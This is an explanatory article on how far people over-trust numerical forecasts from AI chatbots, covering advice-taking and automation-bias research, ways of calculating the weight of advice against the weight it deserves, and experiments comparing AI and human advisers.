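# Over-trust in numerical forecasts from AI chatbots

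## What it means to over-trust a chatbot's forecast

Over-trust in a numerical forecast means giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a woman saving for a flat expects house prices in her city to rise about 2% next year. She asks an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, which forecasts 6% and adds a paragraph on interest rates and housing supply. She now expects 5%, so she stops saving for a bigger deposit and takes out a larger loan to buy before prices go up.

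In *AI is giving people bad money advice*, finance professor Jain (2026) urges readers to be skeptical of a chatbot's confidence when they manage their money. That caution is reasonable, but judging whether this buyer over-trusted this figure requires knowing how reliable such figures usually are.

A numerical forecast is a number for something not yet known, and it can take three forms. A point estimate is a single figure, like the 6%. A probability is the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance that prices rise by more than 3%. A range gives two limits, such as 1% to 8%, ideally with the chance that the truth will fall between them. The form matters because a point estimate alone doesn't show how far off it could be. The buyer could sensibly plan around 6% if the source is usually within one percentage point of the truth, but the same figure should hardly change her plans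 if the source is often off by five.

### The weight given and the weight warranted

The buyer started at 2%, saw the chatbot's forecast of 6% and settled on 5%, so she moved three quarters of the way toward it. Researchers call that share the weight of advice. The warranted weight is the one that would make her final estimate as accurate as possible. If, over many questions of this kind, the chatbot's errors are about as large as hers and unrelated to them, she should have moved halfway, to 4%, and by going to 5% she over-trusted it. If its errors are much smaller than hers, she should have moved nearly all the way to 6%, and by stopping at 5% she under-trusted it. Next year's prices can't show which is the case, because even a poor forecaster is sometimes right.

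Defined this way, over-trust has little to do with how often people use chatbots or how much they like them. Someone who consults one every day but barely shifts her estimates may be giving it too little weight, while a sceptic who reluctantly moves halfway towards a worthless number is giving it too much. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines overreliance as relying on a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, beyond what its capabilities justify. It treats overreliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude that only partly governs it, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. It contrasts overreliance with underreliance, in which people forgo help that would have benefited them.

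Most of the concepts for studying this kind of over-trust come from two older lines of research, one on how people take advice and the other on how they work with automated equipment.

### Taking advice

The standard method in advice research is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise their own. Because the researchers know the true answer, or can wait to learn it, they can compare how much people revised their estimates with how much they should have.

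When advice comes from one other person picked at random, the best general policy is to average the two estimates, giving each a weight of 50%. The adviser is, on average, as good a judge as you are, and when the two of you err in opposite directions, the errors partly cancel. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) summarises earlier experiments in which people typically moved only 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice and lost accuracy as a result. This tendency to stay closer to one's own first estimate than accuracy justifies is called egocentric discounting. Psychologists attribute it partly to overconfidence, since people routinely rate their own judgement above that of their peers.

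So studies usually find under-trust when people advise people, and a move of three quarters, like the flat buyer's, would be unusually large. But the comparison is limited because the method makes everyone commit to a number before they get advice. Many people who ask a chatbot about house prices have no number in mind and may adopt the one it gives them.

### Following a machine instead of checking

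That second situation is closer to automation bias, which researchers studied in aircraft cockpits. Automation bias is following an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays, and in *Automation Bias* they describe the aid's cue as a shortcut that replaces actively looking for information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more loosely for over-relying on an automated system in general, which makes it nearly a synonym for over-trust. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a person can check everything and still give a forecast too much weight.

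Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows an aid that is wrong. The flat buyer makes this error if she borrows because of the 6% forecast when recent sales in her district, which she could look up, point the other way. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. The buyer makes this error if the chatbot doesn't mention that the city's largest employer is closing and she never thinks to ask.

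In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges strayed into a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events as they happened and recommended responses, but made no forecasts. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action on six others.

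Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, even though they could see instruments they knew to be right, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Because the gauges and map were infallible, students should have given the aid no weight wherever it contradicted them, so following it was clearly over-trust. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not.

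The students followed the aid too far even though they underrated it. They estimated that it was right about 81 or 82% of the time, but it was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending actions. This is a good reason to look for over-trust in what people do rather than in what they report. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the same gap between action and report among professionals. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

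In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" attached to every recommendation reduced errors. Instructing students to check each recommendation made no reliable difference either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error beforehand did help. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, though omissions were unchanged. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, reports that experts as well as novices can become lax in monitoring automated systems, and that simple practice does not correct this.

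### Aversion and appreciation

The cockpit studies suggest that people follow machines too readily, but the best-known research on machine forecasts suggests the reverse. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) and means avoiding an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it err, even when it beats the alternative. The paper's five studies tested forecasts from a statistical model.

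In the opening study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers, using real application data to forecast each business student's eventual percentile rank among classmates. The researchers first split them at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another saw the model's forecasts and how far off those were, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay on ten new applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

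The model was the better bet, with an average error of 22 percentiles against 27 for the participants. But people who had watched it perform, and therefore miss, chose it less often than people who had not. The same thing happened in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's. It happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of one's own, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation. Most strikingly, it happened among those who had seen both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model win. (Among those who had seen it win, the drop was too small to rule out chance in one airline study; it was clear in the larger repeat, with 1,036 people.)

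In the admissions study, people who had watched the model rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, against 3.04 for those with no practice. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. People may have lost confidence in the model partly because they expected too much of it. In the larger airline study, people with no practice thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed six. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that a taste for risk leads people to accept a human forecaster's bad misses for the chance of an excellent forecast. That explanation does not fit well with the 2015 data, in which participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

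Logg and colleagues then found what looks like the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave advice more weight when it was said to come from an algorithm than from a person. In their judge-advisor experiments, everyone saw the same number and only the label changed. In one, 215 people forecast where ten songs would stand in the next Billboard chart. The advice was the average of 275 earlier participants' forecasts, and the label credited it either to those people or to "an algorithm". Participants moved 37% of the way towards the advice when it was credited to an algorithm and 21% when it was credited to people. The gap was similar when they guessed a man's weight from a photograph (45% against 30%), which is an estimate rather than a forecast, and when they predicted how attractive someone would find a possible date. When 119 researchers, most of them specialists in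 judgement and decision making, were asked to predict the result of the dating experiment, they expected on average that people would give more weight to advice from a person.

Experience in forecasting weakened the effect. Logg and colleagues asked 301 online participants and 70 American national security professionals the same questions, such as how likely Tesla was to deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the online participants.

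The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues asked for judgements before people had seen any. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. The measures also differ. People choosing whose forecasts will determine their pay must pick one forecaster, but people revising an estimate can move it partway towards the advice. In most of the 2015 studies, the alternative to the model was also the participant's own judgement. To test how much that matters, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past performance. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

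Evidence of algorithm appreciation does not show over-trust. The studies compare two labels, and people can favour the algorithm's label while still giving its number too little weight. Logg and colleagues found this in a further test, where people made a visual estimate with advice from either one randomly chosen person or an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. The researchers calculated that the single person's advice deserved a weight of 50% and the algorithm's 100%. Participants gave them 24% and 34%, so they under-trusted the algorithm by more even though they preferred it. Dietvorst's participants also under-trusted the model, which was the better choice in every condition. In both sets of studies the advice was mostly good, so people had little chance to over-trust it. The cockpit experiment could detect over-trust because the researchers had planted errors in the aid.

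A chatbot's forecast is like the advice in Logg's experiments in that the buyer sees no errors to put her off, because she won't know how the 6% turns out for a year. Otherwise it is unlike anything in these studies. The airline model did one job, and anyone could compare its output with the record. A chatbot will forecast house prices, an election and a parcel's arrival in the same assured style, and good answers on one subject are weak evidence about another. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this breadth can create an illusion of competence at everything, and that readers can mistake polished writing for reliability. But fluent answers don't always persuade people. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students a chatbot's answers to factual multiple-choice questions, and they under-weighted the advice by more than half. It is unclear whether a chatbot's fluent explanations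 across so many subjects lead people to give its forecasts too much weight, or whether people discount them as they discount each other's advice.

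## How to measure the weight people give a forecast and the weight it deserves

The flat buyer moved three quarters of the way to the chatbot's figure. To judge whether she moved too far, researchers have to measure both the weight she gave the forecast and the weight it deserved. Calculating the weight she gave it takes one line of arithmetic, but researchers use different methods, which can give different answers.

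### From three numbers to one weight

The usual formula divides how far a person moved by how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats next month. A chatbot forecasts 160, and the manager settles on 130. He moved 30 out of a possible 60, so he gave the forecast a weight of 0.5. The weight would have been 0 if he had stayed at 100 and 1 if he had adopted 160. A weight below 0 means someone moved away from the forecast, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it.

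The formula gives absurd results when the advice and the first estimate nearly agree. If a manager first estimates 100 coats, the chatbot forecasts 101, and he settles on 105, his weight is 5. If the chatbot also forecasts 100, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore drop such cases. Gaertig and Simmons (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, 2023) had people forecast the total points in American football games, then showed them a statistical model's forecasts and let them revise. They dropped the 4.4% of cases in which the person and the model gave the same number, and another 9.1% in which the two differed by one point.

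Many researchers also cut the ratios off at 0 and 1, so that the manager's 5 counts as 1 and any negative weight counts as 0. The cut at 0 can make people appear to trust a forecast they ignore. If people ignore a worthless forecast but adjust their answers anyway, about half will move towards it and half away from it. The true average weight is 0, but counting the negative weights as 0 makes the average positive. For this reason, Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, cut at −1 and 1 in an experiment that included worthless advice.

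The measured weight can depend heavily on how researchers combine many answers into one figure. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The players then saw a number labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert, and could revise their forecasts. The researchers wrote the numbers in advance rather than using a live chatbot, so the study tested the effect of the labels. When they calculated a ratio for each round and averaged over rounds and then people, the expert's advice got a weight of 0.44, the personal AI's 0.41 and the enterprise AI's 0.38. When they fitted a single weight to all the rounds for each label, the expert and the personal AI both got 0.55 and the enterprise AI got 0.65. Enterprise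 AI ranked last by the first method and first by the second, but the uncertainty around the fitted weights (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI) is too wide to trust either ranking.

The gap arises because a pooled fit gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first estimate. Suppose the manager ignores a forecast 10 coats away from his own and, the next month, moves his estimate 80 coats towards a forecast 100 away. His two ratios, 0 and 0.8, average 0.4, but the pooled weight is 0.79. The average describes his typical response, while the pooled weight is a better guide to his accuracy because a wrong weight causes the largest errors when the disagreement is large. Either is a fair summary, but if one study reports a weight of 0.4 and another reports 0.6, the difference may reflect only the method.

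The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. Schultze and Chen found that people gave most weight to advice at a moderate distance and less to advice that was very close or very far. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews earlier work in which people seemed to ignore the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. So if a chatbot's figures tend to be further from people's guesses than a friend's are, people can give the two different weights even when they trust both equally. Showing everyone the same number under different labels, as Logg and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

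The ratio can't be calculated for people who never made a first estimate. Researchers can instead show different people different forecasts and compare their answers. If answers rise by 6 for every 10 the forecast rises, the forecast's weight is 0.6. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, argue more generally for estimating weights statistically, because ratios cause several measurement problems and limit research to one kind of experiment.

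### What an average weight can hide

Suppose ten managers each start at 100 coats and see a forecast of 160. If all ten settle on 130, they give the forecast an average weight of 0.5. If five stay at 100 and five switch to 160, the average is also 0.5.

The split version is realistic. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, credit Soll and Larrick (2009) with pointing out that weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. According to Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, people in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases and averaged them in only about a fifth.

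The difference affects accuracy. If the managers and the chatbot are each typically off by 20 coats, and their errors are unrelated, managers who average the two forecasts will typically be off by 14. Those who keep their own forecast or copy the chatbot's will still typically be off by 20. The split group's average weight of 0.5 is right, but half its managers under-trust the chatbot and the other half over-trust it.

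How often people ignore advice, compromise with it or copy it varies a great deal between studies. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) combined over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and copying was fairly rare, but in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised with it. Schultze and Chen gave German and Chinese students the same task and found average weights of 0.37 and 0.44, respectively. The most common response was to ignore the advice among the German students and to average it with their own estimate among the Chinese students.

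Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data of Logg and colleagues and found that algorithm appreciation came from people's initial decision whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Those who compromised did not move noticeably further towards an algorithm's advice than towards a person's. The share of people who copy a forecast outright is therefore at least as informative about over-trust as the average weight.

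People choose one estimate when they should average partly because they misunderstand averaging. The experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* confirmed that people often believe the average of two estimates is no more accurate than a typical single one. But that can't be the only reason. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants averaged when combining other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, despite identical feedback about past accuracy.

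### Choices, switches and percentage points

Some experiments make people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In nine of their twelve studies, Gaertig and Simmons asked people to pick, question by question, which of the two would determine their pay. If 60% of the picks go to the adviser, that doesn't mean people give the adviser's forecast a weight of 0.6. Someone who thinks the adviser is slightly better should pick the adviser every time but, if allowed to combine the forecasts, should move only a little more than halfway toward the adviser's. A choice shows which forecaster a person rates higher, but not how much higher, which a weight helps estimate.

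To judge a choice between one's own forecast and an adviser's, we only need to know which forecaster is more accurate. Gaertig and Simmons found that the adviser was more accurate than participants wherever the advice was designed to be good, but less accurate where it was random. Participants who chose the random forecasts were therefore over-trusting them.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers often report a switch rate, the share of people who first disagreed with the advice and then changed their answer to match it. This measure works poorly for probabilities because it counts a move from 51% to 49% as a switch from "yes" to "no" but doesn't count a drop from 95% to 55%.

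Measuring shifts in percentage points can mislead near 0% and 100%. If a homeowner raises her estimate of the chance of a flood from 50% to 55%, the expected damage goes up by a tenth. A rise from 1% to 6% is also five points, but it multiplies the expected damage by six. Someone who starts at 98% can't move up by more than two points however much she trusts the forecast. Researchers can allow for this by comparing odds on a logarithmic scale. A person who starts at 2%, sees a forecast of 20% and ends at 11% has given the forecast a weight of 0.5 in percentage points and 0.72 in log odds. Neither scale suits every purpose, so a weight means little unless researchers say which scale they used.

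None of these measures captures people's confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes between revising a best guess and revising the range of outcomes one thinks possible. The flat buyer could keep her estimate at 2%, giving the chatbot a weight of 0, and still feel much surer of it because the answer sounded thorough.

### Deriving the weight a forecast deserves

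The weight a forecast deserves depends on how far off each forecaster tends to be. We write s for the manager's typical error and a for the chatbot's, where typical error is the square root of the average squared miss over many forecasts, so large misses count heavily. For now, we assume that neither forecaster errs consistently high or low and that their misses are unrelated.

If the manager gives the chatbot a weight of w, his final miss is (1 − w) times his own miss plus w times the chatbot's. Squaring that and averaging over many forecasts gives:

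average squared error = (1 − w)²s² + w²a²

The squaring also produces a term that multiplies the two misses together, but it averages out to zero because they are unrelated. As w rises from 0, the manager's share of the error shrinks and the chatbot's grows. The total is lowest where the two changes balance, which is where (1 − w)s² = wa². Rearranging gives the warranted weight:

w = s² / (s² + a²)

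Bednarik and Schultze reach the same result. In their example, the adviser's average squared error is 1 unit and the recipient's is 3, so the advice deserves a weight of 75%.

Errors are often related, however. The manager and the chatbot may both rely on last winter's sales and both fail to expect a warm spell. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, describes how a group's average estimate loses accuracy when its members influence one another. If r is the correlation between the two sets of misses, running from 0 for unrelated to 1 for moving in lockstep, the average squared error gains the term 2w(1 − w)rsa. Minimising the new total gives:

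w = (s² − rsa) / (s² + a² − 2rsa)

When two equally accurate forecasters make positively correlated errors, the warranted weight is still 0.5, but averaging helps less. With typical errors of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the error to 17.3, compared with 14.1 if the errors were uncorrelated. When one forecaster is more accurate, the correlation shifts the warranted weight further towards that forecaster.

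Schultze and Chen built a task in which the weight a piece of advice deserves is known in advance. They asked 83 German students to estimate annual rainfall in 72 Asian cities from up to five imperfect measurements per city. The students then saw a simulated colleague's estimate and the number of measurements behind it. Since all the measurements were equally precise, the colleague's estimate deserved a weight equal to the colleague's share of the combined measurements. If the colleague had four measurements and the student had two, that weight was two thirds.

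The students were estimating existing quantities with advice from a simulated colleague, so the results are not direct evidence about chatbots. They do show that the same people can give advice too little weight in some cases and too much in others. When student and colleague had equally many measurements, students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 where 0.5 was warranted. When only the colleague had measurements, they gave it 0.89 instead of 1. When they knew the colleague had none and was guessing at random, they still gave the guess a weight of 0.08 instead of 0.

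### The same weight as under-trust and over-trust

Someone whose typical error is 20 might give a forecast a weight of 0.41, the average that Liu and Sinchaisri found for the "personal AI" label. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the forecaster is. The table assumes that the person's errors and the forecaster's are unrelated.

| Adviser's typical error | Warranted weight | Person's typical error at a weight of 0.41 | Lowest error possible | Result |
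|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 8.9 | Under-trust |
| 20 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 | Slight under-trust |
| 40 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 17.9 | Over-trust |

With the worst of the three advisers, the person ends up slightly less accurate than if they had ignored the advice and kept their error of 20. Advice always stops helping at twice the warranted weight, which is 0.4 here. Someone who gave this adviser a weight of 0.3 would over-trust it but still gain from asking. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the adviser with an error of 40 would deserve no weight, and a person who gave it 0.41 would have a typical error of 24.5.

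A weight of 0.41, or even 1, is therefore not evidence of over-trust until someone has measured how accurate the person and the adviser are on that kind of question.

People who can't work out a precise weight could use a simpler rule, which is to average the two forecasts unless one forecaster is much more accurate, and in that case to use the better forecast alone. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that averaging is better than choosing until one forecaster's squared error is three times the other's, which means a typical error about 1.7 times as large. They also find that weighting the forecasts by a rough guess at relative accuracy usually beats this rule. If your typical error is 50% larger than the adviser's, weighting beats plain averaging even when you misjudge the difference by half. Plain averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to detect.

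### Testing claims of overreliance

Weights, choices and switch rates all measure reliance, or how far people follow advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. That definition suits factual questions, but a numerical forecast, such as 160 coats, is almost never exactly right. The nearest equivalent for numerical forecasts is that people give each one roughly the weight it warrants, so good forecasters get more weight than poor ones.

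Some published definitions of overreliance don't work for forecasts. Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers commonly define it as adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or delegating to a system when one shouldn't. By the first definition, a person who sensibly copies an excellent forecaster would be overrelying nearly every time, because nearly every forecast is at least slightly off. Their own broader definition, relying on a model beyond its capabilities, works for forecasts if someone has measured those capabilities.

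Ibrahim and colleagues also counted incidents in which people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. They used three language models to flag these among 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI of all kinds. The flagged incidents show that unchecked reliance can do damage, but not that people relied too much on average, because the database leaves out the occasions when relying on the system helped.

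Better accuracy after advice doesn't show that people gave the advice the right weight. In the first set of rounds in Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the average miss fell from 69.4 to 45.6 once people had seen the advice, but a different weight might have reduced it further. In a later set of rounds, players saw two forecasts labelled as AI, and their final answers missed by 30.3 on average. The mean of the two forecasts would have missed by 25.0. Players would have done better to discard their own first estimates and use that mean, which suggests under-trust, although the comparison covers only one round for each of the 69 players.

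### Where the formula fails

The derivation assumed that neither forecaster errs consistently in one direction. Yaniv et al. (2012) explain that averaging reduces random error, so the average approaches the truth only if there is little or no bias. If the adviser with a typical error of 10 also forecasts 20 too high every time, its average squared error rises from 100 to 500, and its warranted weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Someone who knows about the bias can do better by subtracting 20 from each forecast and then giving it a weight of 0.8 again. If both forecasters share a bias, no weight between 0 and 1 removes it.

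The formula also treats typical error as one stable number. A chatbot that is usually close but occasionally wrong by a factor of ten has a large typical error, so a single weight based on it will be too low for the ordinary answers and too high for the blunders. With such a chatbot, it makes sense to give less weight to a figure that is very far from one's own well-founded estimate. The formula is also less reliable for probabilities near 0% or 100%, where errors can't be symmetrical because a forecast can miss by a lot in only one direction.

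Usually, though, nobody knows the errors. The shop manager could check his past forecasts against his sales records, and ask the chatbot for a forecast each month until he had enough of those to check too. The flat buyer has to decide on her loan long before she could build up such a record.

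## How far chatbot forecasts move people compared with other advice

The flat buyer has no record of the chatbot's forecasts to check, but she can ask herself whether she would have changed her estimate as much for a friend or an estate agent. Researchers have tested versions of this question with several thousand people. In most of the experiments, people gave an AI's number at least as much weight as another ordinary person's, and about as much as an expert's or slightly less. Many did so after saying they would rather hear from a human.

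Only some of these experiments tested a chatbot's forecasts. In others, the researchers chose a number and credited it to an AI, or asked participants to estimate existing facts or decide how much money to invest. Few of the researchers compared the accuracy of the advice with that of the participants' own estimates, so most of the experiments can show which source participants gave more weight, but not whether they gave any source too much.

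### A personal AI and a human expert

The 69 players in Liu and Sinchaisri's city-manager game took part as a university course assignment. In each round, they received a card with a municipal problem and some background figures, and they forecast a number between 0 and 1,000 before and after seeing advice. The first forecast counted for a quarter of the score and the final one for three quarters, so players had good reason to use any advice they thought was sound.

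Participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to the personal AI's advice and 0.44 to the human expert's, a difference small enough to be chance. The design also could not isolate the effect of the label, because everyone received the expert's advice second and on different tasks. Easier questions or growing experience could have hidden a real difference or created a false one.

When players saw two AI forecasts at once, one from the city's "enterprise AI" and one from the personal AI, they gave almost equal weight to each of these and to their own first forecast. The weights fitted to all these rounds together were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the player's own forecast. Equal weights would be ideal if all three forecasts were equally accurate and their errors unrelated.

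A later set of rounds showed how much error players could add by keeping a third of the weight on their first forecasts. The researchers secretly placed the enterprise AI's number as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the answer was 500 and the personal AI's forecast was 560, the enterprise AI's was 440. Averaging the two would have given the exact answer, but players missed by 24.9 on average. Liu and Sinchaisri applied the weights above to these rounds as an illustration. In that calculation, keeping that weight on the first forecast contributed an average of 21.3 to the error and favouring one AI contributed 5.3, though the two can partly cancel out. The calculation does not establish where the players' actual errors came from. Any weight players kept on their own forecasts in these rounds was under-trust, but they had no way to detect that the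 rounds were rigged.

A chatbot's influence also depends on whether people ask for its forecast. In ten other rounds, players had to type a code before a time limit to see the personal AI's number. They got the number in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 20% when it had ten and they had eight seconds to type it. Twenty of the 69 players never got the number, and three got it every time. The weights of 0.41 and 0.44 come from rounds in which the advice appeared automatically, so they include people who would not have sought it. The flat buyer did seek advice, and people who choose to ask may give the answer more weight than the average player did.

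### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

At the University of Osaka, Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, compared how much people rely on numbers from a real chatbot and from other people. The questions were about existing facts, not the future. In the study, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles written by people, by the early language model GPT-2, or by both. For each article, they estimated what percentage a human had written, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. For 45 students, the second estimate came from ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had collected beforehand. For the other 42, it came from a randomly chosen fellow participant. The researchers paid students according to the accuracy of their estimates.

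Students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59 and their peers' estimates 0.33, although the two were almost equally accurate. ChatGPT's estimates missed by an average of 27.9 percentage points and the peers' by 28.1.

Fu and Hanaki also recorded the students' own first errors, which allows a rough estimate of the weight each source deserved. Students who heard from peers had missed by 28.7 points on their own. The peers were about equally accurate, so their estimates deserved a weight of about 0.5, and the students under-trusted them by giving them 0.33. Students who heard from ChatGPT had missed by 29.7 points on their own. If their errors and ChatGPT's were unrelated, its estimates deserved a weight of about 0.53, slightly less than the 0.59 the students gave them. If the errors were strongly related, with a correlation of 0.7, ChatGPT's estimates deserved about 0.60, almost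 exactly what the students gave them.

The students' errors and ChatGPT's were probably related. Averaging two unrelated errors of similar size should cut the typical miss by nearly 30%, but students who saw ChatGPT's advice cut theirs by only about 10%, to 26.6 points. Many of them may instead have copied ChatGPT or ignored it, which would also limit the gain. Either way, this is at most mild over-trust.

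People who give advice more weight also take on more of its mistakes. When ChatGPT's estimate for an article was one point more accurate, the student's final estimate was about 0.7 points more accurate, compared with about 0.5 points for advice from peers. Less accurate estimates reduced final accuracy to the same degree. Students were less likely to improve after poor advice from ChatGPT than after poor advice from a peer.

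In 2025 the researchers ran more sessions with 133 new students and added a group who received estimates from university linguists. Students gave the linguists' estimates a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and those of participants from earlier sessions 0.32. The linguists, whom the researchers had not paid for accuracy, gave the worst advice, missing by about 31 points, compared with about 28 for both ChatGPT and the earlier students. The weights followed the advisers' apparent expertise and had little to do with their accuracy. A weight near a half for the linguists was still reasonable, because they were about as accurate as the students they advised.

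Participants gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 in the first sessions, held in 2023 and 2024, but only 0.51 in 2025, even though the 2025 students used ChatGPT on more days each week. Fu and Hanaki suspect that people had changed their minds about how well AI detects AI-written text. They had also moved a questionnaire from the end of the session to the beginning, which may explain part of the drop.

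Other research that Fu and Hanaki review gives a similar ranking. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found people more likely to take advice labelled as AI than the same advice when it appeared to come from a peer, but Zheng and colleagues (2025) found no consistent preference for AI over peers in numerical estimates. Larkin and colleagues (2022) found that people making medical and financial decisions changed them more in response to human experts than to AI. The flat buyer might therefore be swayed more by a chatbot than by a friend, but probably no more than by someone she regards as a specialist in house prices.

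### What people prefer and what they do

Many people say they would choose a human adviser over an AI. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, tested whether that preference affects what people do with advice. *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк* (Antipov, 2026) describes their three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied investment options and decided how much to invest, with real money at stake. Participants were randomly assigned a human or AI adviser, who recommended an amount, and could then change their decision.

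In all three experiments, advice moved people about equally far whether it came from a human or an AI. In the one experiment that measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations when they got them. The finding also draws on repeated decisions. In a poster on earlier work from the project, Musso and Kappes (2023) reported two experiments in which 138 people played 32 rounds of the investment game and 578 people played 26.

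The researchers suggest that people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a given piece of advice seems useful. Someone may object to what the technology does to jobs and still find its reasoning about a particular fund convincing. Similarly, the pilots who shut down an engine because of a fire message later said that such a message alone was not enough. Feeling sceptical about chatbots therefore does little to stop the flat buyer from being swayed by a particular forecast.

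People's stated opinions of advisers sometimes predict whose advice they follow. Fu and Hanaki asked their students whether AI or humans would judge the articles more accurately, and students gave more weight to advice from the source they had named. Musso and Kappes instead asked which adviser people would prefer, and a general preference may bear less directly on how far to follow a number than a belief about accuracy does.

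Musso and Kappes did not test whether the recommendations were profitable, so equal movement could mean that people over-trusted both kinds of adviser, under-trusted both, or trusted one the right amount and the other too much or too little. Participants were also deciding how much to invest, which depends on their appetite for risk as well as their expectations.

### Investors and the analysts who used AI

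Another large set of experiments found that an AI label does reduce the influence of a forecast. *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes how Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi studied 3,600 Americans' responses to predictions about the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The main experiment had 1,800 participants, all with some investing experience. They first forecast the index's return over the next 12 months, and their forecasts averaged about 8%. They then all read the same short text, which contained a forecast of 5%, and gave a new forecast.

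The text differed only in the source it named. One group read that the forecast came from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, another that it came from Goldman Sachs analysts using advanced AI tools, and a third that it came from an advanced AI model. Investors found the forecast less credible and moved less towards the 5% when AI was involved, even as a tool used by the analysts. Yet before reading anything, they had rated AI as about as capable of financial forecasting as the bank's analysts, and only slightly less trustworthy.

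In further experiments, naming ChatGPT in place of an unnamed AI model did not make the forecasts more persuasive to investors, so unfamiliarity was not the problem. In another version, 600 people judged the forecast before learning its source, and their opinion of it fell when they were told it came from an AI. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI's forecasts. *Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?* (Dew, 2024) links the difference between men and women partly to the idea that an AI lacks the gender biases of human advisers.

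The difference in human advisers may explain much of the contrast with Musso and Kappes's results. Their participants heard from a human adviser, while Verdickt and Stradi's heard from analysts at one of the world's best-known investment banks. In Osaka, too, ChatGPT did much better against fellow students than against linguists. The tasks also differed, with Verdickt and Stradi's investors giving one forecast about a familiar index and Musso and Kappes's participants making decisions over many rounds.

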